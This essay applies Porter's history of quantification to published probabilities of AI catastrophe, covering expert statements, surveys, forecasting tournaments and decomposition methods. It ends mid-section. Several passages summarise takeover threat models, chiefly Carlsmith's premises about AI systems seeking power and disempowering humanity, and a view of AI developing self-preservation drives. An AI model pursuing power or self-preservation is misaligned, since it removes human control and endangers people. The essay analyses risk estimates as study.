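# Numbers, Trust and Distance in Estimates of AI Catastrophe

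## What does it mean to call numbers a technology of trust and distance?

Quantification means describing things in numbers. In public life, people mostly use it to make decisions, such as whether to build a dam or license a drug, and to defend those decisions afterwards. Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote one of the founding works in the historical study of quantification, *Trust in Numbers* (1995, new edition 2020). He wanted to know why people accept figures from experts they have never met and could not check. His answer was mostly political. Officials and professions adopt calculation by strict rules when outsiders distrust their judgement and can make them explain themselves.

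AI policy now has its own numbers. Researchers and executives state probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe. Theorists build mathematical models of a race between developers, and labour economists score occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Legislators and voters don't know the people who produce these figures, much as taxpayers and investors didn't know the people who produced the older public numbers that Porter studied.

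### Strict numbers as an answer to distrust

Porter reverses much of the familiar explanation for the prestige of numbers, in which economists, psychologists and civil servants copied physicists and astronomers, who had succeeded by measuring. In conversations that began in 2017, Porter and Adam Florin, who was then a developer in data visualization, discuss how accountants, bookkeepers and economists worked out their methods to solve their own problems. Porter says these professions wanted the dignity of science but did not import their techniques from it.

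His essay *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) partly accepts the familiar view. Social scientists did hope to resemble physicists, but it is equally true that they hoped to resemble accountants. A manual for American psychologists once advised authors to treat a test of statistical significance like an income tax return, claiming what they were due and no more.

Tax illustrates the reasoning. A government could let citizens decide their own fair share, or it could appoint wise accountants to decide what each household owes. Porter admits that the accountants might do a better job than the tax code. But citizens would dwell on their hardships and good works, and officials using their own judgment would decide differently in different towns, until people suspected them of abusing their power. So governments write rules, tax accountants look for gaps in them,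 and the authorities add more rules. The resulting code lets people who distrust one another settle what is owed, even if they don't believe it measures justice.

Porter uses "objective" as the opposite of "subjective", rather than in its everyday sense of "true". An objective result does not depend on who produced it. *Mechanical objectivity* is the strict form, in which experts follow rules that leave as little as possible to personal judgement, in the hope that any two of them would reach the same figure. The alternative is *expert discretion*, the freedom of a trusted expert or elite to decide by judgement without showing a calculation. Doctors had a good deal of this freedom until fairly recently.

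Porter calls quantification a *technology of distance* because people can use a number produced by public rules without knowing or trusting its maker. Judgement is harder for outsiders to use, since it relies on tacit knowledge and habits shared among colleagues who know each other well. The phrase *technology of trust* describes quantification by its effect, which is to replace personal confidence in an expert or official with a procedure. The middle part of *Trust in Numbers* is titled "Technologies of Trust". The name is slightly misleading, since such procedures flourish where trust is scarce.

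### The Corps of Engineers and the Kings River

Porter's main American case is cost-benefit analysis, which compares everything a project would yield with everything it would cost. The method is now associated with economists, but Porter (2007) points out in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* that engineers practised it first. They worked for the US Army Corps of Engineers, the military agency that builds and runs much of the country's river works.

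Early in the twentieth century the Corps could publish an estimate and expect people to accept it on the agency's authority. It therefore had little need for a standard method, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the chapter of Porter's book that covers the 1920s to about 1960. The congressmen on the oversight committees wanted projects for their own districts and did not check the arithmetic closely. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study all the major river basins, and by the end of the 1930s the agency was using rough counts of benefits and costs in the resulting surveys to restrain its own growing programmes, according to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004).

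The Flood Control Act of 1936 made the comparison of benefits and costs a legal test. Congress would authorize flood works only if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. In practice, the Army Corps of Engineers had to find a benefit-cost ratio above one. Porter has called the Act an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

A ratio like this depends on what sociologists call *commensuration*, which means expressing different things in a common unit so that people can compare them. A prevented flood, a cheaper barge journey and a kilowatt-hour of electricity have no natural unit in common, so the Corps had to convert each into dollars. Every conversion involved a choice about how much freight to expect, what shippers would otherwise pay, or how heavily to discount benefits decades ahead. These choices can decide the result. A benefit of $1 million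 that arrives in fifty years is worth about $228,000 today at an interest rate of 3 per cent and about $87,000 at 5 per cent, so a dam with distant benefits can pass the test at one rate and fail it at the other.

For a few years the Corps made these choices more or less as it liked. According to Porter, the 1936 Act changed little overnight, and it mattered at least as much that Depression-era laws hugely increased spending on water projects, which brought the Corps enemies. Electric utilities regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism, and railroads felt much the same about canals that would compete with them for freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, which had until then been cosy. The utilities argued that the Corps had exaggerated the value of its electricity because it ignored how demand varies over the day. The railroads argued that sheltered bureaucrats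 did not understand what shippers needed. Under questioning, the Corps had to explain its sampling methods, its traffic forecasts, its estimates of savings over other means of transport and its assumptions about interest. The opponents won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to answer that its engineers knew best.

Other parts of the government gave the Corps more trouble than the companies did. The Bureau of Reclamation, in the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the arid West, and its work overlapped with the Corps's wherever one dam could both hold back floods and store water for crops. Both agencies sent Congress a plan in 1940 for one such site, Pine Flat on the Kings River, about 25 miles east of Fresno, California.

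The choice of agency mattered to local farmers. If Pine Flat was a reclamation project, residents would have to pay their share of the costs, according to an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues*, and the Bureau would not build until it had repayment contracts. Reclamation law also limited the acreage for which one owner could receive project water. In "In Numbers We Trust," a 1997 review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz describes small and large farmers manipulating the rival analyses to serve their own interests.

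A presidential directive then tried to take the decision out of politics by assigning the dam to one agency or the other according to whether its irrigation benefits or its flood-control benefits were larger. The Corps and the Bureau measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers, so the directive did not settle the matter, even though its rule looked almost perfectly mechanical. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and by 1940, Porter writes, the process was out of control. The open fighting lasted more than a decade.

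Politicians settled the dispute, to the extent that anyone did. The Flood Control Act of 1944 assigned the Corps to build Pine Flat, but the President then told the Secretary of the Interior to negotiate irrigation contracts for the water. In 1972 a federal district court, in *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company*, thought Congress had apparently settled the matter in favour of flood control. It also observed that Congress, the President and the agencies had said so much that every party could find a quotation for its side. The Corps finished the dam in 1954 and still runs it. Its principal purpose is flood control and water conservation is ancillary, according to *Raising Pine Flat Dam* (2022), a fact sheet from KRCD, the local conservation district. The river irrigates more than a million acres of farmland, according to the same fact sheet.

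Officials concluded that local methods were useless in a national dispute. The agencies first tried to harmonize their analyses by negotiation. When that failed, they looked for principles in economics that none of them could dismiss as another agency's habit, and they recruited academic economists to apply them. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, supervised the work. Each agency lost some of its freedom to plan as it always had. The method survived, and the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* confirms that Congress has relied on benefit and cost figures to justify Corps projects since 1936.

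The order of events is the best evidence for Porter's reading. If a legal demand for numbers were enough to produce strict methods, the Corps would have had them soon after 1936. But it spelled out its methods only around 1940, when hostile and competent outsiders began to criticize them in detail. One case cannot fully separate the effect of distrust from that of money, since budgets and opposition grew together. Porter thinks the money brought the opposition, which seems right for the railroads and utilities but explains less about two agencies that already had overlapping missions.

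### Who keeps the right to use judgement

Porter wants to explain why some experts are allowed to interpret their numbers while others may only report them. Distrust does not explain why people use numbers in the first place. Porter concedes this for accountancy, since there will be numbers wherever there is money.

American accountants lost that freedom. An audited statement tells most shareholders very little, and a perfectly legal one can mislead them badly, so the auditor's frank opinion of the firm would often help. Auditors have reasons not to give one, since announcing that a client is close to bankruptcy is awkward and investors may sue over a favourable opinion that turns out wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession still argued that accountancy was an art of interpretation and that professional judgement would serve the public better than standard categories. They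 largely failed. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without uniform rules, and the accountants set up their own standards board mainly to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything to them.

Their Victorian counterparts, British accountants and actuaries, did better. As Ravetz retells the story in Issues in Science and Technology, the government wanted standardized accounts from insurance firms after some serious scandals. The accountants and actuaries persuaded it to settle for informal, private understandings, partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public.

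Porter also compares the Americans with the French state engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées, the corps responsible for bridges and roads, who calculated the costs and benefits of public works long before the Americans did. The French engineers came from elite schools and belonged to a corps with high standing in the state, and they kept more discretion, so a calculation could inform their decision without dictating it. More generally, Porter says, European elites had enough credibility that they did not need to insist on their objectivity. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play argued in 1885, with some nostalgia, that a hereditary aristocracy could govern almost by instinct, while newcomers to high office needed statistics.

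Porter defines an elite as people who may exercise discretion over matters of public interest. By that standard, a profession that must follow its own rules to the letter is not an elite. Critics, many of them on the left, see cost-benefit analysts as technocrats. Porter agrees that such methods have served to contain or bypass public debate, but he argues that the analysts hold "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Others let economists close to a decision because they assume that the economists add nothing of their own, and showing that an analyst has been creative is a damning criticism. Wise, Morgan and colleagues, in *Ted's Numbers*, a volume for Porter's retirement, similarly argue that modern democracies appeal to numbers because their bureaucracies are weak.

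The impotence is partly a fiction. Accountants quietly make many judgements under the appearance of routine, someone always has to enforce the rules, and Porter regards rule-following as a matter of degree. The rules also do not always rest on settled science. Researchers in psychology and medicine spoke of "the statistical method", but the leading statisticians of the twentieth century disagreed, often vehemently, about how to test a hypothesis. Textbooks blended the rival schools and taught students that there was one correct procedure. For a field under suspicion, a procedure that everyone followed was valuable whether or not it was the best one available.

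Close-knit fields rely less on formal rules. Porter ends *Trust in Numbers* with high-energy physicists, who measure and calculate constantly. Yet Ravetz notes that formal safeguards such as refereed publication are secondary among the leading researchers. The physicists know one another, and they judge a claim partly by their finely graded opinion of the person who makes it. Weak disciplines resemble what Porter calls societies of strangers, where informal ways of settling disagreements work badly and formal rules of method take their place.

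Porter explicitly denies that modern methods of quantification are "evil or false". He is scathing about some figures, such as nineteenth-century asylum cure rates in *Funny Numbers* (2012), but he does not long for the older way of governing. He tells Florin that if a few officials handed out welfare according to their own sense of need, they might well respond more to the suffering of people near to them, and the system would be especially bad for anyone they saw as different. Rules enforce a kind of equality. Discretion failed outright in Ravetz's example, the British epidemic of "mad cow" disease, which he blames largely on official complacency, including the failure to build a database of the affected herds.

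### Four conditions

Porter's cases suggest that strict numbers gain authority where four conditions hold, though he does not list these conditions himself. For each condition, he describes a case in which it was missing or weak.

1. The institution that produces the number is distrusted or exposed. American accountants were in this position. The French state engineers were much less so, and could calculate without letting the calculation decide.
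2. Outsiders press it to justify itself, and have the power to make refusal costly. The Corps felt little of this while friendly committees ran the hearings, and a great deal once the railroads and the Bureau of Reclamation had arrived.
3. A rule limits the judgement of whoever makes the number. Without a shared rule a number settles nothing between rivals, which is what went wrong on the Kings River.
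4. The audience is at a distance, and has to use the number without knowing its maker. Leading physicists mostly judge the work of people they know, and rely less on formal procedure.

The conditions concern a figure's authority and have no direct bearing on its accuracy. A figure could meet all of them and still be badly wrong, just as a company's accounts can comply with the law and still hide that it is failing. A well-informed expert may also give a good estimate that meets none of the conditions.

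### The numbers in AI policy

A *subjective probability*, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects something. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 0.1 expects it about as much as drawing the only black ball at random from an urn of ten balls. The number describes that person's state of mind, and two people with the same evidence may give different numbers.

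*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One speaker may mean the death of everyone and another a permanent loss of human control, and many give no date by which the event would have to happen.

A *race model* applies game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to rival developers. Each developer can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and each gains by finishing first. The modeller assumes values for the prize and the danger, then calculates how much safety the developers would choose.

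An *exposure score* rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually break the occupation into tasks or abilities, have people or software rate each one, and combine the ratings into a single figure. This is commensuration again, since it puts drafting a letter and calming an angry customer on one scale.

*Structural risk* is danger that arises from competition, incentives and the distribution of power, rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user. Race models describe a simple form of it, in which every developer may act sensibly given what the others are doing, but all of them may still end up with less safety than any of them wanted.

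## How are probabilities of AI catastrophe produced?

A published probability of AI catastrophe rests heavily on somebody's subjective probability, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, as an insurer counts past fires in similar houses. Some experts state their probability in an interview or a post. Survey organisations collect thousands of estimates and report the median. Forecasting tournaments reward people for thinking harder about their estimates, and some analysts split the question into smaller ones and multiply the answers.

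### Personal statements

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as Shendruk reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that week that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

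People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe follow no set rule. They choose the event, the period, the conditions and the degree of precision, and need not show any reasoning. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts human extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. It also relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 per cent within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown comes first. His overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks regulation is likely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates at the extremes, with 99 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

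Estimates can also lose details as people repeat them. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. In the summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), it became "this decade", although the article itself has the correct period. Shendruk, who wrote her piece to warn readers against the number, paraphrased it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

The public also hears from an unusual selection of experts. Irving repeated his estimate in a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it concedes that people with something to say were the most likely to agree to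 an interview and that safety teams were overrepresented. These people may still know something that outsiders don't, since they have worked at the companies that build the most capable systems. But a listener can't tell how much of an estimate comes from that knowledge. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told the interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

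### Surveys of researchers

In a survey, the organizers decide in advance what to ask and whom to invite. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known series of these surveys since 2016. It published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using responses collected in December 2024.

AI Impacts collected the addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences and in one leading journal. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. For its main question on catastrophe, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the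 human species", without setting a deadline.

The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures, up to 100 per cent. A newspaper can therefore accurately report either "10 per cent" or "18 per cent" from the same answers. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less.

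| Answers collected | Respondents | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task | Median for extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The doubling in the last column may exaggerate the rise in alarm, because a similar gap appeared within a single year's survey. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and the median was 5 per cent. It asked others about the same outcome brought about by a human failure to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second median should not be higher, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts suggested that different people had answered the two questions and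 that the middle of the field lay close to the divide between 5 and 10. People tend to give round numbers, so a small change in the group of respondents can move the median from 5 to 10. The same thing may have happened between 2023 and 2024, though the forecast dates for advanced AI also moved closer, which gives researchers a reason to worry more.

Wording affected the answers in the 2023 round too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions of the extinction question, three with a median answer of 5 per cent and one with a median of 10. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports that round, found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The largest effect of wording in the series was on dates. In the 2024 answers, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing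 every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is presumably made of tasks, yet the two answers are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large.

About nine in ten of the people invited did not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some required respondents to assume that machines would come to outperform humans. If many sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the survey overstates the field's concern. According to the report on the latest round, the sample probably includes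 too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supplied the addresses. If Hubinger and Nanda are typical of their colleagues, which is far from certain, this gap would make the survey understate the field's concern.

Who is asked can affect the estimate more than how the question is worded. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who let their answers be shared, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. People who thought the risk was small would have had less reason to attend.

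To investigate why experts differ so much, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and said how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Two researchers can therefore picture different kinds of machine when they answer the same question about extinction, and a median combines their answers.

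Field also found that the least worried participants were the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In the results table, 63 per cent of participants had never heard of it or knew only the name, which does not fit the abstract's claim that just 21 per cent had heard of it. Field concludes that better explanation of the basic concepts would help. That may be right, but worry could also come first, since people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, and most of them came through the fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated, so the comparison between professions is weak.

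Researchers have also asked chatbots the AI Impacts question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers, and the figure in the title matches the latest human median. The match is not independent evidence, because language models learn from published text, which includes many earlier surveys and many experts' estimates of 10 per cent.

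### Tournaments and panels

A survey respondent can answer in a few seconds and loses nothing by being careless. Forecasting tournaments try to fix this by scoring people's forecasts. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30 per cent chance. If she reports 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 0.1 to sound reassuring, it rises to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

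In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The participants included specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or two. They first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters.

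Few people changed their minds, even after months in which the organisers rewarded them for persuading one another. Each group had some reason to trust itself over the other. The superforecasters had shown they could judge probabilities well, though on short-range questions with quick feedback. The AI experts knew the technology better, but some may have entered the field because they already feared AI.

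Ordinary scoring cannot settle a dispute like this, because many of the forecasters will be dead by 2100, and if AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to reward. *Reciprocal scoring* instead rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In its simplest form, the organisers divide people into two groups that cannot communicate, and penalise each person by the distance between her forecast and the other group's median. She knows that the other group has much the same evidence and faces the same incentive, so her best guess at their answer may be her own best estimate of the truth. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used a version of this, asking participants to predict other people's forecasts as well as to make their own.

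Reciprocal scoring works only if each group expects the other to be looking for the truth. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1 per cent but expects the other group to settle on 5 per cent minimises her penalty by answering 5. If everyone has read that AI researchers say 10 per cent, 10 per cent is a safe answer whatever the evidence. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully about questions whose answers nobody can check, but it also rewards them for agreeing on a convention, whether or not it is accurate.

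It can also produce figures that readers misunderstand. The Institute asked members of LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several descriptions of AI progress by 2030. On average they expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose the "rapid" one. The Institute's report at first presented such results as plain probabilities. But a panellist could be certain that progress will fall short of "rapid" and still expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to disagree. The Institute restored the original wording after criticism from readers, according to an update in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

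In late spring 2026 the Institute also asked about a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr summarised in Greek, called the Institute's polling the best attempt available. Bloomberg concluded that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but still found the odds worrying.

After the 2022 tournament, the Institute addressed disagreement more directly by bringing together a "concerned" group, whose median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and a "skeptical" group, whose median was 0.12 per cent. The participants discussed their reasons at length and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Neither group moved much towards the other. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to one of the best short-term cruxes would be expected to narrow the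 gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups' estimates for the distant future were much closer. For a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. The groups may therefore disagree partly about how soon AI could do such harm, but it is hard to say how much, because the two sets of estimates cover different outcomes.

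Other panels rely on discussion alone, without scoring forecasts. In a Delphi study, organisers collect experts' ratings, show them a summary of the group's answers, and let them revise over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The panel judged that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical countermeasures, that number fell to five. The study's threshold for catastrophe was far lower than the tournament's, which helps explain why its figures sound far more alarming. Its examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single very severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage.

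### Splitting the question into steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out an argument in six premises and gave each a probability, instead of asking people for one overall number (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, 2021). In this scenario, the catastrophe happens if all six premises hold by 2070.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people: 65 per cent.
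2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems: 80 per cent.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars: 65 per cent.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 per cent.
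6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95 per cent.

Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true. The 40 per cent for the fifth premise, for example, is the chance of total disempowerment in a world where AI systems have already caused enormous damage. Under that reading the rules of probability allow simple multiplication:

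0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5 per cent. A reader who disagrees can see which premises they dispute and recalculate. For example, someone who thinks the third premise is twice as likely, and accepts the rest, gets about 10 per cent. Readers cannot correct a personal statement or a survey median in this way.

The multiplication is mechanical, but Carlsmith chose and worded the premises and assigned all six values by judgement, and small changes in those values can change the total a lot. Lowering every premise by ten percentage points, a change a careful person might easily accept, reduces the total to about 1.6 per cent. Raising them all by ten points, with the last capped at 100 per cent, gives about 12.7 per cent, nearly eight times as much. Carlsmith called the 5 per cent a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" and said that his main aim was to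 lay out the arguments for debate. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he did not give new values for the premises.

Carlsmith also warns that the number of steps can distort the answer, and includes an appendix to guard against this. People hesitate to call anything in the future nearly certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 per cent can reach at most about 53 per cent in a six-step argument and about 12 per cent in a twenty-step one, even if the longer version only divides the same argument into smaller steps. People may also forget to judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. If AI systems have already escaped control and done a trillion dollars of damage, the problem has turned out to be harder than many people expected, so the later premises deserve higher probabilities than they would get on their own. A long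 argument can therefore make a catastrophe look less likely than its author believes. The total also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as misuse by humans, so it is not Carlsmith's probability of every kind of AI catastrophe.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne estimate the probability of doom by considering how humanity might survive. They begin with a short argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four "survival stories", each a way the argument could fail. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might lead it to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail,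 so the probability of doom is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

This is mathematically the same operation as Carlsmith's, but doubt has the opposite effect on the result. Suppose someone finds all four survival stories far-fetched and gives each a one-in-five chance of coming true if the earlier ones have failed. Her probability of doom is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If she is just as doubtful about Carlsmith's premises and gives each of them one in five, she gets less than 0.01 per cent. The results differ because Carlsmith's premises are steps towards disaster, whereas the survival stories are ways to avoid it. Neither layout is wrong, and a careful person could use both to see whether her answers agree.

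Another way to limit judgement is to start from history. A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and the share of those cases that ended badly gives a starting probability. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several sets for extinction caused by advanced AI by 2070. They yield probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets them. Freitas-Groff concludes that they justify concern but do not support the view that doom is more likely than not. The past cases are real, but the historical record does not determine which ones to use, and that choice can change the estimate more than a thousandfold.

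Some economists work backwards from a published p(doom) to a yearly risk. Models of economic growth that include the danger of extinction usually need a risk for each year, which nobody has measured, so the modeller calculates the yearly risk that would produce the published figure. Economists call this calibration, and they normally do it with measured quantities such as growth or interest rates. If the risk is the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years means about 1 per cent a year, while 10 per cent over the years from 2026 to 2100 means about 0.14 per cent a year. The median of 10 per cent on AI Impacts' main question has no deadline, so a modeller who wants to use it has to assume one.

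## Does Porter's argument fit these probabilities?

Porter based his argument on accountants, engineers and statisticians, so applying it to forecasts of AI catastrophe is an extrapolation. It fits the forecasters' situation better than their numbers. Many outsiders distrust the forecasters, and most of their audience are strangers. Public rules let strangers use the older numbers without knowing who had made them, but a personal p(doom) does not come from such rules.

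### A distrusted field with few examiners

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that most academics regarded research on catastrophic AI risk as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Most of this research now happens inside AI companies, which have products to sell, or at non-profits that depend on a small circle of donors. Transformer is not hostile to the field, since its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of those donors.

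A field in this position might adopt strict methods to win credibility, as parapsychology did. Porter says that statistical testing entered psychology partly through parapsychology, whose claims were so suspect that its researchers needed any evidence of objectivity they could find. Distrust has not pushed AI safety researchers very far towards formal rules. According to Transformer, they often post their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a discussion forum, because they think journals and conferences are too slow for the subject.

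One reason may be that nobody has forced them. The Corps of Engineers explained its interest rates to the railroads because Congress held the hearings and controlled the money. A researcher who declines to state a p(doom) loses no budget, and one who does need not defend the reasoning line by line. Funders have the most power over the field, and the largest did not insist on strict numbers when it entered.

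Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) describe how that happened in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a study based partly on interviews with people in AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out which donations do the most good. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), at first advised against funding MIRI, an early AI safety institute. Open Philanthropy changed its mind in 2015 after a "shallow investigation" of informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. Karnofsky concluded that no existing field held the relevant expertise, and others at the organisation thought that neither expert surveys nor extrapolations from current progress were reliable. So a movement famous for ranking charities by lives improved per dollar chose this cause largely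 by judgement, and its funders were behaving as an elite by Porter's definition.

### Judgement in the form of a number

Hubinger introduced his estimate with the words "I personally think". By contrast, the statistician Karl Pearson wrote, in a passage that Porter quotes, that a scientist must "strive at self-elimination in his judgments" and give an argument that holds for every other mind as well as his own. Pearson's philosophy of science appealed strongly to American social scientists.

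No existing procedure would lead two experts to the same p(doom), so the figure is expert discretion in numerical form. The numbers in Porter's cases depend less on who produced them. A benefit-cost ratio keeps much of its usefulness when nobody knows which engineer calculated it, since a rival can redo the calculation. An anonymous estimate of "10 per cent" is almost useless, and people repeat Hinton's figure because he gave it.

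Porter's argument partly fits AI Impacts' survey medians. Another team could repeat the procedure, but the rules cover only how to collect and count opinions. Respondents still form their opinions privately, by whatever method they like.

A p(doom) may still gain authority by resembling numbers that do follow rules. People have learned to respect percentages through weather forecasts, opinion polls and unemployment statistics, and "10 per cent" looks the same whether it comes from a large sample or a hunch. Taillandier and colleagues, who cite Porter only in passing, found something similar in effective altruism's measures generally. Its criteria look rigid but "largely accommodate the subjective preferences, intuitions and value judgements" of self-taught people.

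But their interviewees were candid about this. One, discussing calculations about the far future, called expected values "kind of like magic numbers". Hinton gave a similar warning about his 10 per cent. So if a p(doom) does have borrowed authority, audiences must be missing such warnings or trusting the number despite them.

### Experiments on numbers and trust

Psychologists have tested the related question of whether people trust a figure less when its source admits doubt about it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total, and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

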